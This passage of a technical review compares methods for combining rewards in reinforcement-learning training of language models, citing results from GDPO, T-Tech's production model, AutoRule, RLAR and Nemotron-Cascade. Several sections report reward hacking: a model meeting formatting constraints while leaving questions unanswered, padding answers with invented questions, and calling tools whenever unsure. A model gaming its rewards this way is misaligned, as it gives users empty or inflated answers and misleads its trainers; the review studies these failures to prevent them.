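| B | 1 | 4 | −0.28 | +0.55 | +1.14 |
| C | 0 | 6 | +0.28 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| D | 0 | 8 | +1.39 | +0.34 | −1.00 |

The reward model's scores have twenty times the variance of the check's, so the raw sum reinforces both answers that fail the check. Rescaling gives the two rewards equal influence and ranks B first, but it still reinforces D, which fails. The gate makes both failing answers less likely, but it also reinforces the weak answer A.

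In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested separate rescaling on models learning to call software tools. Their correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and their format reward was 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 30.2% with ordinary GRPO and 32.8% when each reward was rescaled separately. Correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, correct formatting fell to 0%, probably because, without the division, a difference of several points in correctness produces a much larger update than a one-point difference in format.

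Rescaling each reward separately does not correct for overlap between rewards. If a format score and a length score rise and fall together, adding them counts their shared variation twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, corrected for these correlations and obtained higher training rewards than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, but accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower. The correction can also make a reward's effective weight negative, so that training pushes that reward down. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the second reward once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the correctness and format rewards were nearly identical, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

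### Gates and weights

Liu and colleagues also compared lowering a reward's weight with adding a gate. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With the gate, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Without it, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit, because short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones and the model still learned to write them.

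| Length reward | How the rewards were combined | AIME 2024 accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | Raw sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | Rescaled separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | Raw sum | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | Rescaled separately | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the version with both the gate and separate rescaling avoided a loss of accuracy. A four-point difference on AIME is little more than one problem, but this version also scored highest on two of the four other tests. With the gate in place, lowering the weight of the length reward steadily increased the number of long answers, as expected.

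### Empty answers in a corporate model

The Russian company T-Tech wanted a single model to serve more than 200 internal applications. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) found that formatting and other instruction errors made up 38% of failures in a sample of the company's traffic. They therefore trained the model to satisfy constraints that a program could check. The average reward rose, but answers became much shorter. In one example, the system prompt required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five people has them. The model wrote the seven letters on separate lines and did not answer the question.

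The team compared several corrections on an 8-billion-parameter model. The most successful one combined the verifier's score v with a reward model's score s, which it compared with a threshold α for each prompt:

- v + 1 if v > 0 and s > α
- v − 0.5 if v > 0 and s ≤ α
- v if v ≤ 0

An answer that meets every constraint therefore earns 2 if it is good enough and 0.5 if it is not. The table shows the share of constraints each model met on a Russian version of IFEval.

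| Training | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 76.5% |
| DPO | 75.0% |
| Verifier with a penalty from an LLM judge | 76.4% |
| Verifier with a length penalty | 79.4% |
| Threshold from a reference answer | 79.1% |
| Threshold from the supervised model's answers | 79.3% |
| Threshold from a stronger model's answers | 80.2% |

The best result came from setting the threshold α to the average reward-model score of eight answers to the same prompt from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Reward-model scores do not share a baseline across prompts, so a fixed threshold would be strict on some prompts and lenient on others. The Qwen model is also stronger than the model being trained, so the trained model cannot reach that average without changing how it writes.

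The comparison supports this explanation only in part. All three thresholds varied by prompt, so the comparison does not show how much better they are than the fixed threshold Pyatkin and colleagues used in an otherwise similar formula. The lead over a simple length penalty was under one point. IFEval checks only whether answers meet the constraints, so these scores cannot show whether the answers stopped being empty.

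### Joint training and merged specialists

The model also exploited T-Tech's other rewards. With the general reward model, it lengthened its answers by inventing further questions and answering them, so Tsymboi and colleagues added a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty. With an exact-match reward for tool calls, it called a tool whenever it was in doubt, so they added training examples in which no tool was suitable.

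They then trained three specialists from the same 32-billion-parameter supervised model, each on its own prompts and reward, and merged them by interpolating between their weights. For comparison, they trained the supervised model on all three rewards at once, applying each reward to its own kind of prompt. In-house Arena uses LLM judges to score answers to requests from T-Tech's traffic.

| Model | In-house Arena | Russian IFEval | Tool calls, English | Tool calls, Russian |
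|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 66.0 | 78.7 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| General specialist | 70.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| Instruction specialist | 64.3 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 59.8 |
| Tool specialist | 62.7 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| Merged specialists | 69.6 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| Joint training | 70.3 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 |

Each specialist improved mainly at its own task. The instruction specialist lost 1.7 points on In-house Arena but gained 2.4 on a Russian version of Arena-Hard, so the reward with a threshold apparently prevented a general collapse into empty answers. Merging the specialists kept nearly all of the tool-calling gain and about three-quarters of the In-house Arena gain, but less than a third of the instruction-following gain. Joint training left instruction following below its starting point.

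Joint training can work. A jointly trained model that started from the general specialist and trained for 1.7 times as long came close to the merged model on every test, and Yin and colleagues' mixed runs improved both mathematics and chat. Tsymboi and colleagues prefer merging because it avoids searching again for the right mixture of prompts whenever they add a skill. But merging needs a search too. The team tried all three orders of combining the specialists, and the worst lowered English tool calling to 67.8, below the supervised model.

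### Adding written criteria to a reward model

A reward model's score can also be added to a score for meeting explicit criteria. *AutoRule* used DeepSeek-R1 to explain why one answer in each of 256 pairs was better, extract rules from its reasoning and merge the duplicates. During training, a small Llama model judged each answer against these rules, and the reward was the reward model's score plus the Llama model's rescaled score.

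With this reward, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for GRPO with the reward model alone and 16.8% for a version tuned to limit length. The paper's headline improvement of 28.6% is relative to the length-limited version. In longer runs of two passes through the data, the win rate fell after step 52 in the reward-model run but not in the AutoRule run. The length-limited version also held steady on prompts like those in training, so the rules were not the only way to prevent the decline.

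The judge's prompt required answers to be concise as well as to follow the rule. Two versions that lacked the conciseness requirement, the rescaling or both scored 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the baselines. The gain therefore depended on a preference for brevity and on giving the rules enough influence in the sum, as well as on the rules themselves.

### Choosing a reward for each prompt

In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of reward for each prompt. A GPT-5 agent chooses a scorer from a library or, if none is suitable, writes a checking program or downloads a specialized reward model. The researchers trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat, and averaged their scores over all the tests.

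| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| One Skywork reward model for everything | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 as judge for everything | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Rewards assigned by hand to each domain | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The single reward model did badly partly because it did not account for answer formats. The tests required one format for GSM8K and another for harder mathematics, but the trained Qwen model used the second for both, so it scored zero on GSM8K. Much of RLAR's advantage over the single reward model therefore comes from formatting. RLAR's lead over the GPT-5 judge is only one or two points. Training with the hand-assigned rewards lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 60.5% to 42.4%, even though those rewards checked GSM8K answers, so that run may have had some other problem.

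Two further tests support matching rewards to prompts. In the first, results fell on almost every benchmark when the program picked a scorer at random from the same library. The second used 400 sets of answers from RewardBench 2. A GPT-5.1 agent that chose one of 50 reward models for each prompt identified the best answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 51.5% for the average of all 50 models' scores.

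### The order of stages in published recipes

*Olmo 3* uses different rewards for different types of prompt within one reinforcement learning stage: answer checks for mathematics, unit tests for code, constraint checks for instruction following and an LLM judge for chat. The 32B Think model still got worse at chat during that stage, despite the chat reward.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA instead trained one skill after another. They began with a reward model on general requests, then used the gated reward for instructions, an answer check for mathematics, unit tests for code and finally a reward for repairing software. The table tracks their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model through these stages.

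| After | Arena-Hard | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 24.3 | 81.1 | 63.1 |
| Reward model | 93.1 | 56.2 | 25.6 | 81.8 | 72.3 |
| Instructions | 90.2 | 81.3 | 40.4 | 82.3 | 72.7 |
| Mathematics | 89.3 | 84.3 | 41.0 | 83.3 | 72.4 |
| Code and software | 89.5 | 81.9 | 41.7 | 83.3 | 74.6 |

Training with the reward model raised the programming score by nine points without any programming-contest prompts, while all the later stages together added about two. Wang and colleagues attribute the nine-point gain to less repetition and rambling, which left more room to finish a solution. The same stage lowered the IFEval score by almost 14 points. The instruction stage more than reversed this loss but lowered the Arena-Hard score by about three points.

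In early experiments on a model that could answer with or without reasoning, training on instructions before training with the reward model gave much worse results. Yet *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts instructions first, followed by tool use, science and formatting. It then trains one model to combine the abilities of several specialized ones, uses rewards based on human preferences, and ends with long documents, code and software. The best order seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

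These reports are good evidence of what developers do, but they seldom isolate the effect of a reward. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, each stage also changes the prompts, the answer limit and the number of updates. An early test comes closer to isolating the effect: leaving mathematics prompts in the reward-model stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, which suggests that the reward model scored mathematics answers inaccurately.

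### What combining rewards costs

Adding rewards usually requires running more models. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. *AutoRule* judges every answer separately against each rule. Training T-Tech's three specialists took 28, 40 and 62 hours on 32 GPUs, about 4,200 GPU-hours in total, in addition to supervised training. But choosing scorers can save money. RLAR used 24 million tokens from a paid model and 72 GPU-hours, compared with 120 million tokens and more than 288 GPU-hours when GPT-5 judged every answer.

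Combining rewards can also improve one skill while weakening another. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for both accuracy and brevity, the share of AIME answers over the length limit fell from 71.3% to 0.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 63.7% to 56.9%, even though they rescaled each reward separately.

In the programming experiments, adding a third reward for code that runs without errors reduced such errors on all four benchmarks. The average share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points on all four when the rewards were rescaled separately, but rose on three when they were summed without rescaling. With three rewards, models trained with either method passed almost the same share of tests, so separate rescaling lost the advantage it had with two.
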